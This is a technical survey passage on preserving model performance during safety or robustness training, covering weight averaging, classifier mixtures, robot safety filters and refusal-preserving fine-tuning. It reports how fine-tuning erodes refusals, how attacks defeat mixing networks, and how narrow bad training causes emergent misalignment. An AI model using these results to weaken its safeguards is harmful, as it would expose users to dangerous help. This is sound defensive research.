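Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA) gives each of the three blocks its own mixing weight. The developer fixes the average of the three weights, then adjusts the individual weights to make about 2,000 high-reward answers from the aligned model as likely as possible. This needs no data on the abilities it is meant to preserve. Using six or nine blocks worked slightly worse than three, probably because the extra mixing weights overfitted the alignment data.

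HMA improved the frontier over plain averaging, but the gains on a larger model, Zephyr-7B-β, were small. Its reading comprehension score rose from 37.47 to 38.93 and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of a reference system 9.32 per cent of the time, up from 8.10 per cent.

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which in their formula gives the aligned model only a fifth of the weight. It would be surprising if that small a share kept the full reward, so the experiments may have used α as the weight on the original model instead. Developers are therefore better off running their own sweep over α than copying the value.

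### Tests on newer models

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning covers much more than safety, so this tests averaging after general post-training. They mostly averaged along an arc between the two sets of weights, and straight-line averaging gave similar results.

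The table shows their results for Gemma-3-12B. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| α | MMLU-Pro (%) | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval (%) | Hard maths problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.35 | 0.024 | 19.41 | 16.31 |
| 0.4 | 44.25 | 0.219 | 40.67 | 38.75 |
| 0.5 | 44.07 | 0.265 | 47.50 | 42.98 |
| 0.9 | 41.43 | 0.430 | 76.16 | 55.06 |
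| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.82 | 0.533 | 77.08 | 55.82 |

Averaging recovered the lost knowledge score and reduced overconfidence. With α = 0.4, the averaged model beat both the original and the fine-tuned model on MMLU-Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a default that works well across benchmarks, but at that value the model lost almost 30 points on IFEval and 13 on maths. The best α depends heavily on which ability matters, and only values near 1 kept most of what the model had learned from instruction tuning. Values above 1, which exaggerate the changes from fine-tuning, badly damaged the model, and its IFEval score fell from 75.4 per cent at 1.1 to 10.3 per cent at 2.0.

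*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied WiSE-FT to models fine-tuned for reasoning, averaging the weights of early and late checkpoints. The averaged model was more likely to solve a contest problem at least once in several attempts. However, the fine-tuning was unrelated to safety.

Results for combining reasoning with safety are less encouraging. *ReasonAny* (2026) merged DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with a separate safety-tuned model. The reasoning model scored 86.43 per cent on GSM8K, but simple linear merging reduced the score to 50.57 per cent. The paper's own, more selective method scored 85.44 per cent and matched the safety model's resistance to attacks.

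The weights of two specialist models may differ much more than those of a model and its safety-tuned copy, so this doesn't show that averaging fails in the simpler case of a model and its copy. A more direct test would average s1.1-32B with the DirectRefusal version that Huang and colleagues trained from it, and measure reasoning and harmful answers at each α.

### RiFT starts from a robust model

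A developer can also start with the robust model and improve its nominal performance. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, ICCV 2023) presents RiFT, which does this by retraining one layer of an adversarially trained image classifier on clean images.

To choose the layer, RiFT first attacks the training images. It then searches each layer for the weight change that most increases the loss on the attacked images, limiting the change to 10 per cent of the size of the layer's weights. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points in one layer and 53.03 points in another. The less sensitive layer evidently had spare capacity.

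RiFT fine-tunes only the least sensitive layer, for ten passes over clean images. It then averages the robust and fine-tuned weights with a mixing coefficient α. It chooses the α that gives the highest clean accuracy while lowering robust accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. The best α was usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Robust accuracy before (%) | Robust accuracy after (%) |
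|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 81.46 | 83.44 | 53.63 | 53.65 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 57.10 | 58.74 | 30.15 | 30.17 |
| WideResNet34-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.41 | 87.89 | 55.40 | 55.41 |
| WideResNet34-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 52.78 | 55.31 | 26.07 | 26.17 |

RiFT raised clean accuracy across three networks by an average of 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. The gain was only about a third of a point when RiFT started from networks trained with TRADES. The gain can also be small compared with the accuracy originally lost. An ordinary WideResNet34-10 reaches about 95 per cent on CIFAR-10, and RiFT recovered half a point of the almost eight-point gap.

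The choice of layer to fine-tune affected robustness but had little effect on clean accuracy. Fine-tuning all layers of the ResNet18 gave 83.56 per cent clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy to 52.66 per cent. Zhu and colleagues picked checkpoints by their accuracy on test images, so the gains may be slightly overstated. The results still show that adversarial training had reduced clean accuracy more than necessary.

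### Diluting a safety behaviour

The main objection to averaging is that it partly restores the model from before safety training. A two-point loss may be acceptable on a maths test, but not on refusing the most dangerous requests, which the model must do almost every time.

Suppose the reference model refuses such a request 10 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model refuses it 99.9 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the log-odds of refusal (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusing to that of complying) change linearly with α. This is true if the models differ only in their final layer and the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies.

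| α | Dangerous requests answered (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 |

At α = 0.8, the model answers six times as many dangerous requests, even though its refusal rate falls by only half a percentage point, a drop that looks negligible on a benchmark.

Real models can lose safety faster than this. Hu and colleagues measured safety with ToxiGen, a test of hateful language on which higher scores are better. The instruction-tuned Gemma model scored 86.4 and the pretrained model 43.2. A mix with 10% pretrained weights scored 58.2, losing about two thirds of the improvement, while IFEval and maths scores fell by less than a point. At the same setting, Qwen2.5-7B's ToxiGen score fell from 82.8 to 58.1.

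Hu and colleagues argue that a merged model is always at least as safe as the pretrained one, but the averaged Qwen models all scored below the pretrained model's 60.3. The differences are small, and ToxiGen may be a crude measure here, since the pretrained Gemma model and three of its merges have identical scores. The sharp drop near α = 1 is still a clear reason not to judge an averaged model by its general benchmarks. Even merges of individually safe models were highly misaligned in experiments cited by *AlignMerge* (2025).

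A developer can guard against dilution by setting a maximum failure rate for each serious kind of harm and rejecting every α that exceeds it. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that intermediate mixtures often beat both parents on average preference scores, but a high average can hide rare failures. The developer also needs enough test prompts to detect those failures, and a fresh set to confirm the chosen α, because the best result in a sweep may be partly luck.

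Fixed prompts can miss weaknesses that an attacker would find. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) points out that earlier work on safety-aware merging relied on static tests over narrow sets of models or skills. Developers should therefore optimise attacks against the averaged model itself, since an attack that narrowly failed on the fine-tuned model may succeed on the averaged one. If no α below 1 passes these tests, the developer needs another way to preserve nominal performance.

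## Freezing the original model and training an added part

Weight averaging gives every input the same blend of old and new weights. A developer can instead leave the original model unchanged, train a second component for attacked or hazardous inputs, and set how much that component contributes to the output for each input. The original model loses none of its abilities, as in the earlier example of a program that sends only harmful requests to a refusing model. Nominal performance depends on how often the second component takes over on ordinary inputs and how much worse it performs on them than the original model.

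Let f be the share of nominal inputs on which the switch wrongly fires, and c the number of points lost on those inputs. The nominal loss is

$$\text{loss} = f\times c$$

If the original model classifies 90 per cent of these images correctly and the added part 60 per cent, c is 30 points. With f = 2 per cent, the loss is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points, whereas using the added part for everything would lose 30 points. If a chatbot's added part is a stock refusal, c is the original model's whole score on those inputs, so a model that solves 90 per cent of maths problems would lose 1.8 points at the same f.

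False alarms may also cluster. If most of them occur on toxicology questions, the model could become useless to toxicologists while its average score barely changes. A less sensitive switch lowers f but sends more attacks to the unprotected original model.

### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, combined an ordinary image classifier with an adversarially robust one. For each class i, the mixture's probability is

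$$p_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

where g is the accurate classifier's probability, h is the robust classifier's, and α is the weight on the robust one. The table shows an invented example with two classes and α = 0.6.

| Photograph of a dog | Accurate classifier (dog, cat) | Robust classifier (dog, cat) | Mixture (dog, cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.64, 0.36 |
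| Attacked | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.57, 0.43 |

The mixture can classify both a clean image and an attacked one correctly, even when the robust classifier is wrong on the clean image and the standard classifier is wrong on the attacked one. This works when the robust classifier is unsure of its mistakes on clean images but confident in its correct answers under attack. In one robust network that Bai and colleagues measured, the gap between the top two probabilities averaged 0.43 for mistakes on clean images and 0.77 for correct answers under attack.

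The same reasoning gives a guarantee. An attacker can make the accurate classifier favour a wrong class by at most 1, which adds at most 1 − α to that class's lead. If the robust classifier favours the right class by at least m under every permitted disturbance, it contributes at least αm in the other direction. The mixture therefore keeps the right answer whenever

$$m \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

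With α = 0.6, the robust classifier needs a lead of 0.67. With α below one half, no lead is large enough, because m can't exceed 1.

This guarantee conflicts with preserving nominal performance because it requires α to be at least one half on attacked images, while keeping the original outputs exactly requires α = 0 on clean ones. Bai and colleagues therefore trained a mixing network to set α for each image, using internal features from both frozen classifiers. They trained it on clean and attacked images, with a loss that rewarded both a correct final answer and a preference for the classifier better suited to that kind of image.

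On CIFAR-100, the best mixture had 85.21 per cent accuracy on clean images and 38.72 per cent under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. The robust classifier alone had about 75 per cent on clean images and 43 per cent under attack, and the accurate classifier had 91.38 per cent on clean images. The mixture recovered ten of the 16 points of clean accuracy separating the two classifiers. A developer would lose the same six points by sending a random 38 per cent of clean images to the robust classifier, equivalent to a false-alarm rate far above 2 per cent.

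### Attacks on the mixing rule

An attacker can also target the mixing network, since a disturbance that pushes α towards zero exposes the accurate classifier. Bai and colleagues adapted their network from an earlier attack detector that other researchers had defeated by attacking the detector and the classifier together. They trained three versions of the network against different attacks and tested each version on all of those attacks. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 with an older robust classifier, whose accuracy on its own was 69.17 per cent on clean images, 40.86 per cent under PGD and 36.98 per cent under AutoAttack.

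| Attack used in training | Clean (%) | PGD without the network's gradients (%) | PGD with them (%) | AutoAttack with them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without the network's gradients | 83.99 | 40.04 | 30.59 | 23.54 |
| PGD with them | 83.96 | 39.80 | 34.48 | 26.37 |
| Parts of AutoAttack with them | 80.90 | 39.26 | 38.92 | 32.94 |

The top version kept nearly all of the robust classifier's protection against an attacker unaware of the mixing network. When AutoAttack had access to the network's gradients, it brought the top version's accuracy 13 points below the robust classifier's. Training against stronger attacks recovered nine of those points but lowered clean accuracy by three points. Bai and colleagues also added a term to AutoAttack that directly lowers α, but this reduced the bottom version's accuracy only from 32.94 to 32.80 per cent.

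The later *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed α instead of a mixing network and makes the robust classifier's confidence more informative. A formula with three adjustable numbers increases the top class's lead when the classifier is confident and reduces it when two classes have similar scores. After a one-off attack on about 1,000 images, a grid search for these numbers and α takes under ten seconds on a laptop.

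Compared with the robust classifier alone, MixedNUTS gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and lost 0.87 points under attack. Adaptive smoothing gained 9.99 points and lost 3.95 with the same two classifiers, so it is the better choice for a developer who cares most about nominal performance.

Both methods run two classifiers on every image. Bai and colleagues report that MixedNUTS needs as little as 25 per cent more computing than the robust classifier alone. If the accurate classifier accounts for nearly all of that increase, the mixture needs about five times as much computing as the accurate classifier alone, which is the relevant comparison for someone adding protection to an existing system.

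### Why nominal performance is harder to hold in robots

In closed-loop control, each movement a robot makes changes what its cameras see next, whereas a classifier's answer to one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which learns from human demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the sponge in the basket" into arm movements. If an added part moves the arm to a place that no demonstration covered, the VLA has to act on unfamiliar images, and its next movement may take the arm further off course.

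Multiplying f by c can therefore badly underestimate the loss. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the added part wrongly intervenes on 2 per cent of them. If each intervention independently has a 10 per cent chance of ruining the task, the robot avoids ruin with probability

$$(1-0.02\times0.1)^{100}\approx 0.82$$

So about 18 per cent of tasks fail, although the added part changes only two movements in a hundred.

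A common added part for avoiding obstacles is a safety filter that uses a control barrier function. With d as the distance to an obstacle, the filter requires

$$\dot d \ge -\kappa d$$

which means the arm must approach more slowly as it gets closer. With κ = 2 per second, it may approach at up to 20 centimetres per second from 10 centimetres away, but at only 2 centimetres per second from 1 centimetre away. The filter replaces a forbidden movement with the nearest permitted one and passes all others through unchanged. With no obstacle nearby, it preserves the VLA's behaviour exactly.

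### VLA-Stem

Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Stem*, replaced the filter with a small neural network, the Stem policy, trained by reinforcement learning. The VLA stays frozen, and the two work together as follows:

1. The VLA receives the camera images and proposes a short sequence of movements, which the system converts into a path for the gripper.
2. At each control step, the Stem policy receives this path, the arm's current position, and the position and size of nearby obstacles.
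3. The Stem policy outputs the movement that the arm makes.
4. At the end of the sequence, the VLA receives new images and proposes the next path.

The Stem policy issues every command, even when there is nothing to avoid. Freezing the VLA therefore doesn't guarantee nominal performance here, and the Stem policy has to learn to follow the VLA's path. Part of its reward is

$$r = e^{-k\,d^*}$$

where d* is the distance from the nearest eligible part of the path, including any difference in the gripper's orientation. This acts as a soft spatial limit, because leaving the path lowers the reward gradually. If k were 10 per metre, a detour of 5 centimetres would reduce this reward from 1 to 0.61, and one of 20 centimetres would reduce it to 0.14. Only the current segment of the path and the next few are eligible, so the arm can pause for a moving obstacle and then continue without losing its place.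 The policy also earns a reward for finishing the task and a penalty for collisions.

Training starts without obstacles, then adds fixed ones and finally moving ones. A teacher policy also receives task information unavailable in deployment, such as the target object's position. The final student policy learns without that information, using the same rewards plus a KL penalty for departing from the teacher's actions. This transfers new recovery skills to the student, whereas the distillation described earlier keeps the student near a reference model.

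The table compares the frozen VLA, π0.5, with and without an added part, over 3,200 simulated episodes per setting. Success means finishing the task without a collision. The filter here constrains only the gripper.

| Task | Obstacles | VLA alone, success (%) | Filter, success (%) | Filter, collisions (%) | Stem, success (%) | Stem, collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | none | 71.7 | 71.7 | – | 73.3 | – |
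| | fixed | 3.3 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 52.2 | 23.2 |
| | moving | 1.3 | 9.6 | 28.5 | 41.5 | 31.2 |
| Stow an object | none | 61.4 | 61.4 | – | 70.6 | – |
| | fixed | 0.0 | 35.0 | 26.1 | 57.8 | 17.6 |
| | moving | 2.6 | 16.8 | 26.6 | 59.5 | 12.0 |
| Stack cubes | none | 74.5 | 74.5 | – | 75.2 | – |
| | fixed | 17.3 | 23.7 | 45.1 | 51.4 | 33.5 |
| | moving | 12.5 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 54.2 | 7.8 |

VLA-Stem kept nominal performance on all three tasks and averaged 52.8 per cent success with obstacles, compared with 23.7 per cent for the filter. When picking up a cube, the two methods collided about equally often, so VLA-Stem's advantage on that task came from finishing it after avoiding the obstacle. Zou and colleagues found that the filter's corrections often spoiled the grasp or pushed the arm so far from its usual path that the VLA couldn't recover.

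Some of the advantage probably comes from extra training. The Stem policy trained for about 82 million simulated steps with a reward for finishing the task, while the VLA had only 100 demonstrations of each task. This would explain why success at stowing objects rose by nine points even without obstacles. VLA-Stem still collided in about a fifth of the episodes with obstacles, even though it received the obstacles' exact positions.

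Zou and colleagues also fine-tuned the VLA itself on demonstrations of obstacle avoidance, which averaged only 17 per cent success with obstacles. They trained a separate model for each task and type of scene, and their figures for scenes without obstacles repeat the original model's, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the fine-tuning reduced nominal performance.

### Fewer collisions through unfinished tasks

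To test the soft limit, Zou and colleagues trained a version that had to match the VLA's movement at every time step. The results are for stowing objects:

| Obstacles | Strict matching, success (%) | Strict matching, collisions (%) | Soft limit, success (%) | Soft limit, collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | – | 70.6 | – |
| Fixed | 47.8 | 3.7 | 57.8 | 17.6 |
| Moving | 14.5 | 21.9 | 59.5 | 12.0 |

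With fixed obstacles, strict matching led to far fewer collisions than the soft limit, but 48.6 per cent of its episodes ended with neither a collision nor a finished task, compared with 24.6 per cent for the soft limit. A robot that never reaches the hazardous part of a task will have few collisions. In a more extreme case with moving obstacles, a Stem policy trained without the VLA's path collided in only 1.6 per cent of episodes but never picked up the cube.

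The result without obstacles is puzzling, because a policy that copied the VLA perfectly would have scored 61.4 per cent. Strict matching evidently failed to produce a good copy, so its poor performance may be partly due to training difficulties. Removing the teacher did even more damage with obstacles, reducing success to 5.3 per cent with fixed ones and 9.0 per cent with moving ones.

On a real robot arm, VLA-Stem reduced collision rates from 73–100 per cent to 20–40 per cent, and matched the VLA's success rate when there were no obstacles. However, each setting had only 15 trials, and the obstacles carried markers that made them easy to locate.

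### Preparing the model for a filter

Given the filter's low success rate, another possible remedy is to train the VLA to continue its task after an intervention. A VLA trained only on direct movements to the basket has not been trained to approach it from the side, where a filter may send it. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by varying the demonstrations. This approach changes the original model, so it gives up the guarantee that comes with freezing.

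They fine-tuned two VLAs on 200 demonstrations of each task, 50 of which were ordinary in every setting. Depending on the setting, the other 150 were also ordinary, followed varied paths with nothing in the way, or went around an obstacle in several directions. In each of the 20 test runs per setting, an obstacle blocked the direct path of a real robot arm. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, whether or not the arm hit the obstacle.

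| Model and task | No filter, ordinary (%) | Filter, ordinary (%) | Filter, varied paths (%) | Filter, avoidance paths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 30 | 5 | 65 | 75 |
| π0.5, close a drawer | 45 | 5 | 75 | 90 |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 35 | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| GR00T N1.5, close a drawer | 70 | 40 | 70 | 90 |

The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none with it. But with the filter on, π0.5 almost never completed tasks if it had been trained only on ordinary demonstrations. Adding demonstrations with varied paths restored most of the lost ability, even though none of them involved avoiding obstacles. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still put the sponge in the basket in 50 per cent of runs after training on varied paths and 60 per cent after training on avoidance paths.

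Huang and colleagues explain the benefit by comparing the states in the training data with those the robot reaches under the filter. Let D₀ be the distance between the two distributions with ordinary demonstrations alone, and D₁ the distance with varied ones alone. If a share β of the data is varied, the combined distance is at most

$$(1-\beta)D_0+\beta D_1$$

With β = 0.75, D₀ = 0.8 and D₁ = 0.4, the limit is 0.5. The inequality always holds, but it helps only if the varied demonstrations are closer to the states that the filter produces. The higher success rates in the experiments are indirect evidence that they are.

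The varied demonstrations can't replace the filter. After training on varied paths, π0.5 without the filter avoided collisions in 80 per cent of sponge runs, and in only 50 per cent with unfamiliar obstacles. Huang and colleagues report no tests with a clear path, so it is unknown whether the varied demonstrations made the models worse at their ordinary tasks.

### Delays, stale information and frozen mistakes

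An added part also has to run fast enough for the robot. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a filter for a robot that receives 20 commands a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each. Their filter takes 49 milliseconds on average on a powerful workstation, so a slower computer would miss the deadline. Finding the objects takes 19 of those milliseconds, and calculating a safe movement takes 11.

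A filter that locates obstacles only once saves time, but its information soon becomes outdated. On one set of tasks with moving obstacles, the arm collided in 90.5 per cent of episodes with such a filter, compared with 90.0 per cent with no filter. Updating the positions at every step reduced this to 30.5 per cent. On a set of longer tasks, the updating filter cut collisions from 82.0 to 34.0 per cent but also reduced task completion from 63.5 to 45.5 per cent.

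Such a filter must also identify which object the robot is meant to touch. Park and colleagues infer this from the VLA's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image most affect its output. When the attention is unclear, the filter treats every object as an obstacle, which can stop the arm from reaching its target.

Freezing a model preserves its faults as well as its skills. *SafeLoop* (2026) describes a system that returns the robot arm to an earlier state when it predicts danger. The system reduced hazardous events in simulation by about 82 per cent while maintaining task success. However, once the arm has returned, the frozen VLA may repeat the movement that caused the danger. To prevent that, a developer has to change the VLA or add a part that can choose a different movement, and then measure nominal performance again.

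## Keeping a model safe while fine-tuning it for a task

Developers often face the reverse of the problem discussed so far. A hospital may take a chatbot that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it on medical notes. The task is now the new goal, safety is the behaviour to preserve, and the reference model is the safe model from before the task training. The penalty form becomes

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

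where $L_{\text{keep}}$ now measures how far the model's safe behaviour has changed. Distillation, replay, gradient projection and weight averaging all carry over with the roles exchanged.

As with weight averaging, a one-point loss may be tolerable on a maths test but not on a safety test. If the rate of harmful answers rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the model helps with twice as many dangerous requests. The developer may also lack the original safety data because the company that made the model hasn't released it.

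### How harmless data weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless task data can make a model less safe. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) found this even with LoRA when they trained three chat models for one pass through Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with human-written answers. In *Guardrails in Logit Space*, Bach and Tran (2026) did the same with Alpaca, a larger instruction set. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, as judged by an automatic classifier.

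| Model | Training data | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Dolly | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 0.0 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 1.4 | 25.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 0.0 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 1.4 | 13.8 |

A likely reason is that nearly every example in such data shows the model doing what the user asked. A model that complies with everything would fit these data well, so training on the task loss does not preserve refusals. The earlier finding that training on generic prompts can erode a trained trait fits this explanation. The damage also depends on the data. After training on commonsense reasoning questions, the models that Bach and Tran tested complied with at most 0.19 per cent of harmful prompts, although they measured this with a cruder test, searching for refusal phrases.

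### Seven ways to use a little alignment data

One remedy is to add examples of good behaviour to the task data, but these can cover only a few of the situations in which the model should behave well. Selective generalisation means training a model so that a new skill spreads to new situations while unwanted behaviour does not. In 2025, researchers compared seven methods for achieving this, using less than a quarter as many examples of good behaviour as task examples.

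In one setting, they trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice. This can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. The task was to give bad medical advice, so the ideal model would do that and behave normally everywhere else. They used about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers as alignment data.

In the other setting, they taught a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer, which was always right, and the model confirmed it. The model improved at maths but also began to confirm wrong answers, even about medicine and capital cities. The alignment data showed the model correcting mistakes about capital cities.

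The seven methods were:

- mixing the alignment examples into the task data, with or without extra weight
- a KL penalty for departing from the reference model on the alignment examples
- a penalty on changes to internal representations of those examples
- gradient projection
- direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers
- O-LoRA, which keeps the LoRA updates for task and alignment perpendicular to each other
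- Safe LoRA, which adjusts the task update using the weight difference between an aligned model and its unaligned version.

Simple mixing failed because the model learned the alignment examples without behaving well more generally. Giving the examples enough weight to prevent misbehaviour made the model worse at the task. The KL penalty gave a better trade-off than the more elaborate methods, but no method removed it. Results in the maths setting varied widely between runs.

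Mixing and the KL penalty used the same examples, so the difference probably comes from the training target. The reference model had not written the alignment answers, so mixing trained the model to imitate answers from another source, as off-model replay does. The KL penalty kept the model's probabilities close to its own earlier ones. Replaying the reference model's own answers might have narrowed the gap, but the comparison didn't include it.

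The subject of the alignment data also mattered, since only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers on that topic. A developer fine-tuning a medical assistant should therefore not expect examples about capital cities to keep it safe with patients.

### A penalty that follows the risk

A fixed KL penalty restrains harmless and dangerous examples equally. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary its strength during training:

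1. A risk estimator gives the current batch a score s between 0 and 1.
2. The score sets the weight β on the KL penalty, between a chosen minimum and maximum.
3. The model trains on the task loss with weight 1 − β and on the KL divergence from the reference model with weight β.

The second step uses

$$\beta=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s$$

With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, a batch with s = 0.05 has β = 0.14, so the task loss has 86 per cent of the weight. At s = 0.9, β is 0.82 and the task loss has 18 per cent.

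Goel and colleagues offer two estimators. One is a linear classifier applied to the reference model's activations at the end of a request, before the model writes anything. It scores a harmful request above a harmless one more than 90 per cent of the time. The other is a judge, a separate language model (gpt-oss-20b) that grades written answers for harmfulness. The classifier adds very little computation, while using the judge means generating answers from both the reference model and the model in training, then grading them. Neither estimator is needed after training.

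To prevent sudden changes in β, a developer can average each score with earlier ones, but this delays the response to danger. If the running average is 0.05 and a new score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, the average rises only to 0.135 and β to 0.21. A single dangerous batch among harmless ones would then get almost no extra restraint.

In the main test, Goel and colleagues trained five models for 20 passes over 300 harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, all five answered 96 to 97 per cent of harmful requests. With the adaptive penalty, they answered between 1.7 and 9.1 per cent, at most 3.4 points more than before fine-tuning. With constrained fine-tuning, an existing method, they answered 4.3 to 14.0 per cent.

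This test provides little evidence about whether adapting the penalty helps. Every example is harmful, so the score should stay high throughout and the method should behave much like a strong fixed penalty. Harmless data such as Dolly's instructions can also weaken refusals, but they would get low scores, and the penalty would fall towards its minimum when the model needs protection. Goel and colleagues report that their method also preserves safety on benign data, but an estimator that looks for harmful content has no obvious way to detect this damage. The penalty's minimum weight may therefore matter more than the adaptation.

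### Holding the refusal tokens in place

Bach and Tran restrict the penalty to a few tokens instead. Their method, safety token regularisation, works as follows:

1. Pick words that are common in the aligned model's refusals. They used "I", "cannot" and "can't".
2. Run the frozen reference model and the model in training on the same task examples.
3. At every position, compare the logits that the two models give to the chosen tokens.
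4. Add the squared differences to the task loss and update the LoRA weights.

With ℓ⁰ for the reference model's logits and ℓ for the new model's, the loss over T positions and K tokens is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\ell^{0}_{t,k}-\ell_{t,k}\big)^2$$

The aim is to keep refusals as likely as before, but the formula penalizes only changes to the logits of refusal tokens, and a token's probability also depends on the logits of the other possible tokens. Suppose the model can begin its answer with "I" (logit 5), which starts a refusal, or "Sure" (logit 3). The probability of "I" is 88 per cent. If training raises the logit of "Sure" to 7 and leaves "I" at 5, that probability falls to 12 per cent while the penalty stays at zero.

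The method still worked well in tests. On Alpaca with LoRA of rank 32, holding the token "I" kept Llama-2's rate of harmful answers at 0.0 per cent, compared with 31.7 per cent for plain LoRA. On Llama-3.1 the rate was 1.5 per cent, compared with 14.5 for plain LoRA. SaLoRA, an earlier method that protects safety features during LoRA training, had rates of 4.4 per cent on Llama-2 and 1.4 on Llama-3.1. Loss on the Alpaca test examples rose only from 0.79 to between 0.80 and 0.81. Each training step took 581 milliseconds instead of 435, about a third longer.

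It is less clear that refusal words are the reason, because holding randomly chosen tokens also made the model safer. Bach and Tran are unsure why. The penalty may work partly by making training gentler overall. In their commonsense experiments, plain LoRA's average accuracy fell from 66.8 per cent at rank 16 to 50.8 at rank 32, while the regularised model stayed near 67.5. This drop suggests that the learning rate was too high for plain LoRA at rank 32. A lower rate might have improved both its accuracy and its safety.

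*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* selects the tokens whose probability increases most, on average, between the unaligned and aligned versions of a model. It compares the probabilities that the two versions give each token along the aligned model's responses to harmful questions. The top 50 tokens include "I", "Such", "cannot" and "provide". In Qwen2.5-7B, adding 5 to the logits of these 50 tokens cut the rate of harmful answers from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent. When 50 random tokens were boosted instead, the rate was 35.0 per cent.

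Boosting the 50 tokens is evidently enough to produce refusals. But banning them raised the rate only to 41.5 per cent, so most of the model's safe answers don't depend on them.

During fine-tuning, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* applies a KL penalty to the chosen tokens, with more weight on those that differed most between the two models. A harmful training answer can make even the reference model less likely to refuse, which would weaken the target for the penalty. The method therefore also computes the reference model's predictions with the request removed, and blends them with its predictions with the request included. When up to 10 per cent of the training data was harmful, the method kept the success rate of harmful requests to 5.75–9.27 per cent on StrongREJECT, but the rate was higher on HarmBench, at 13.5–29.5 per cent.

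### Choosing task data by optimal transport

If the task data contains harmful examples, a developer can try to remove them before training. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with optimal transport, which measures how far apart two collections are by the smallest total distance needed to move one onto the other. The distance between two examples is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their representations.

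The method has five steps:

1. The frozen safe model reads each request with its answer, and its last-layer activation at the final token represents the example.
2. The developer supplies 50 trusted examples of the task and 5,000 harmful examples from a public dataset.
3. Every task example starts with the same weight.
4. Over 250 rounds, gradient descent changes the weights to bring the weighted data closer to the trusted set and further from the harmful one.
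5. The developer discards the fifth of the examples with the lowest weights and fine-tunes on the rest, with more emphasis on those with higher weights.

With P(w) for the weighted task data, Q for the trusted set and M for the harmful set, the fourth step minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OT}(P(w),Q)-\lambda\,\mathrm{OT}(P(w),M)$$

Suppose each reference set has one example and λ = 0.5. Task example A is 0.2 from the trusted example and 0.8 from the harmful one, so each unit of weight on A adds 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. Task example B is 0.6 from the trusted example and 0.3 from the harmful one, so each unit of weight on B adds 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. Moving weight from B to A therefore lowers the total. With many trusted examples, each must receive an equal share of the weight, which discourages putting all the weight on one kind of task example.

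Wang and colleagues tested this on sets of 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Harmful answers" is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully. The task score is accuracy for AGNews, a news classification task, and a language model's grade from 1 to 5 for the other tasks.

| Task | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Harmful answers, transport weighting (%) | Task score, ordinary fine-tuning | Task score, transport weighting |
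|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlimOrca, general instructions | 42.6 | 19.7 | 3.76 | 3.90 |
| AGNews | 29.1 | 5.4 | 87.6% | 85.9% |
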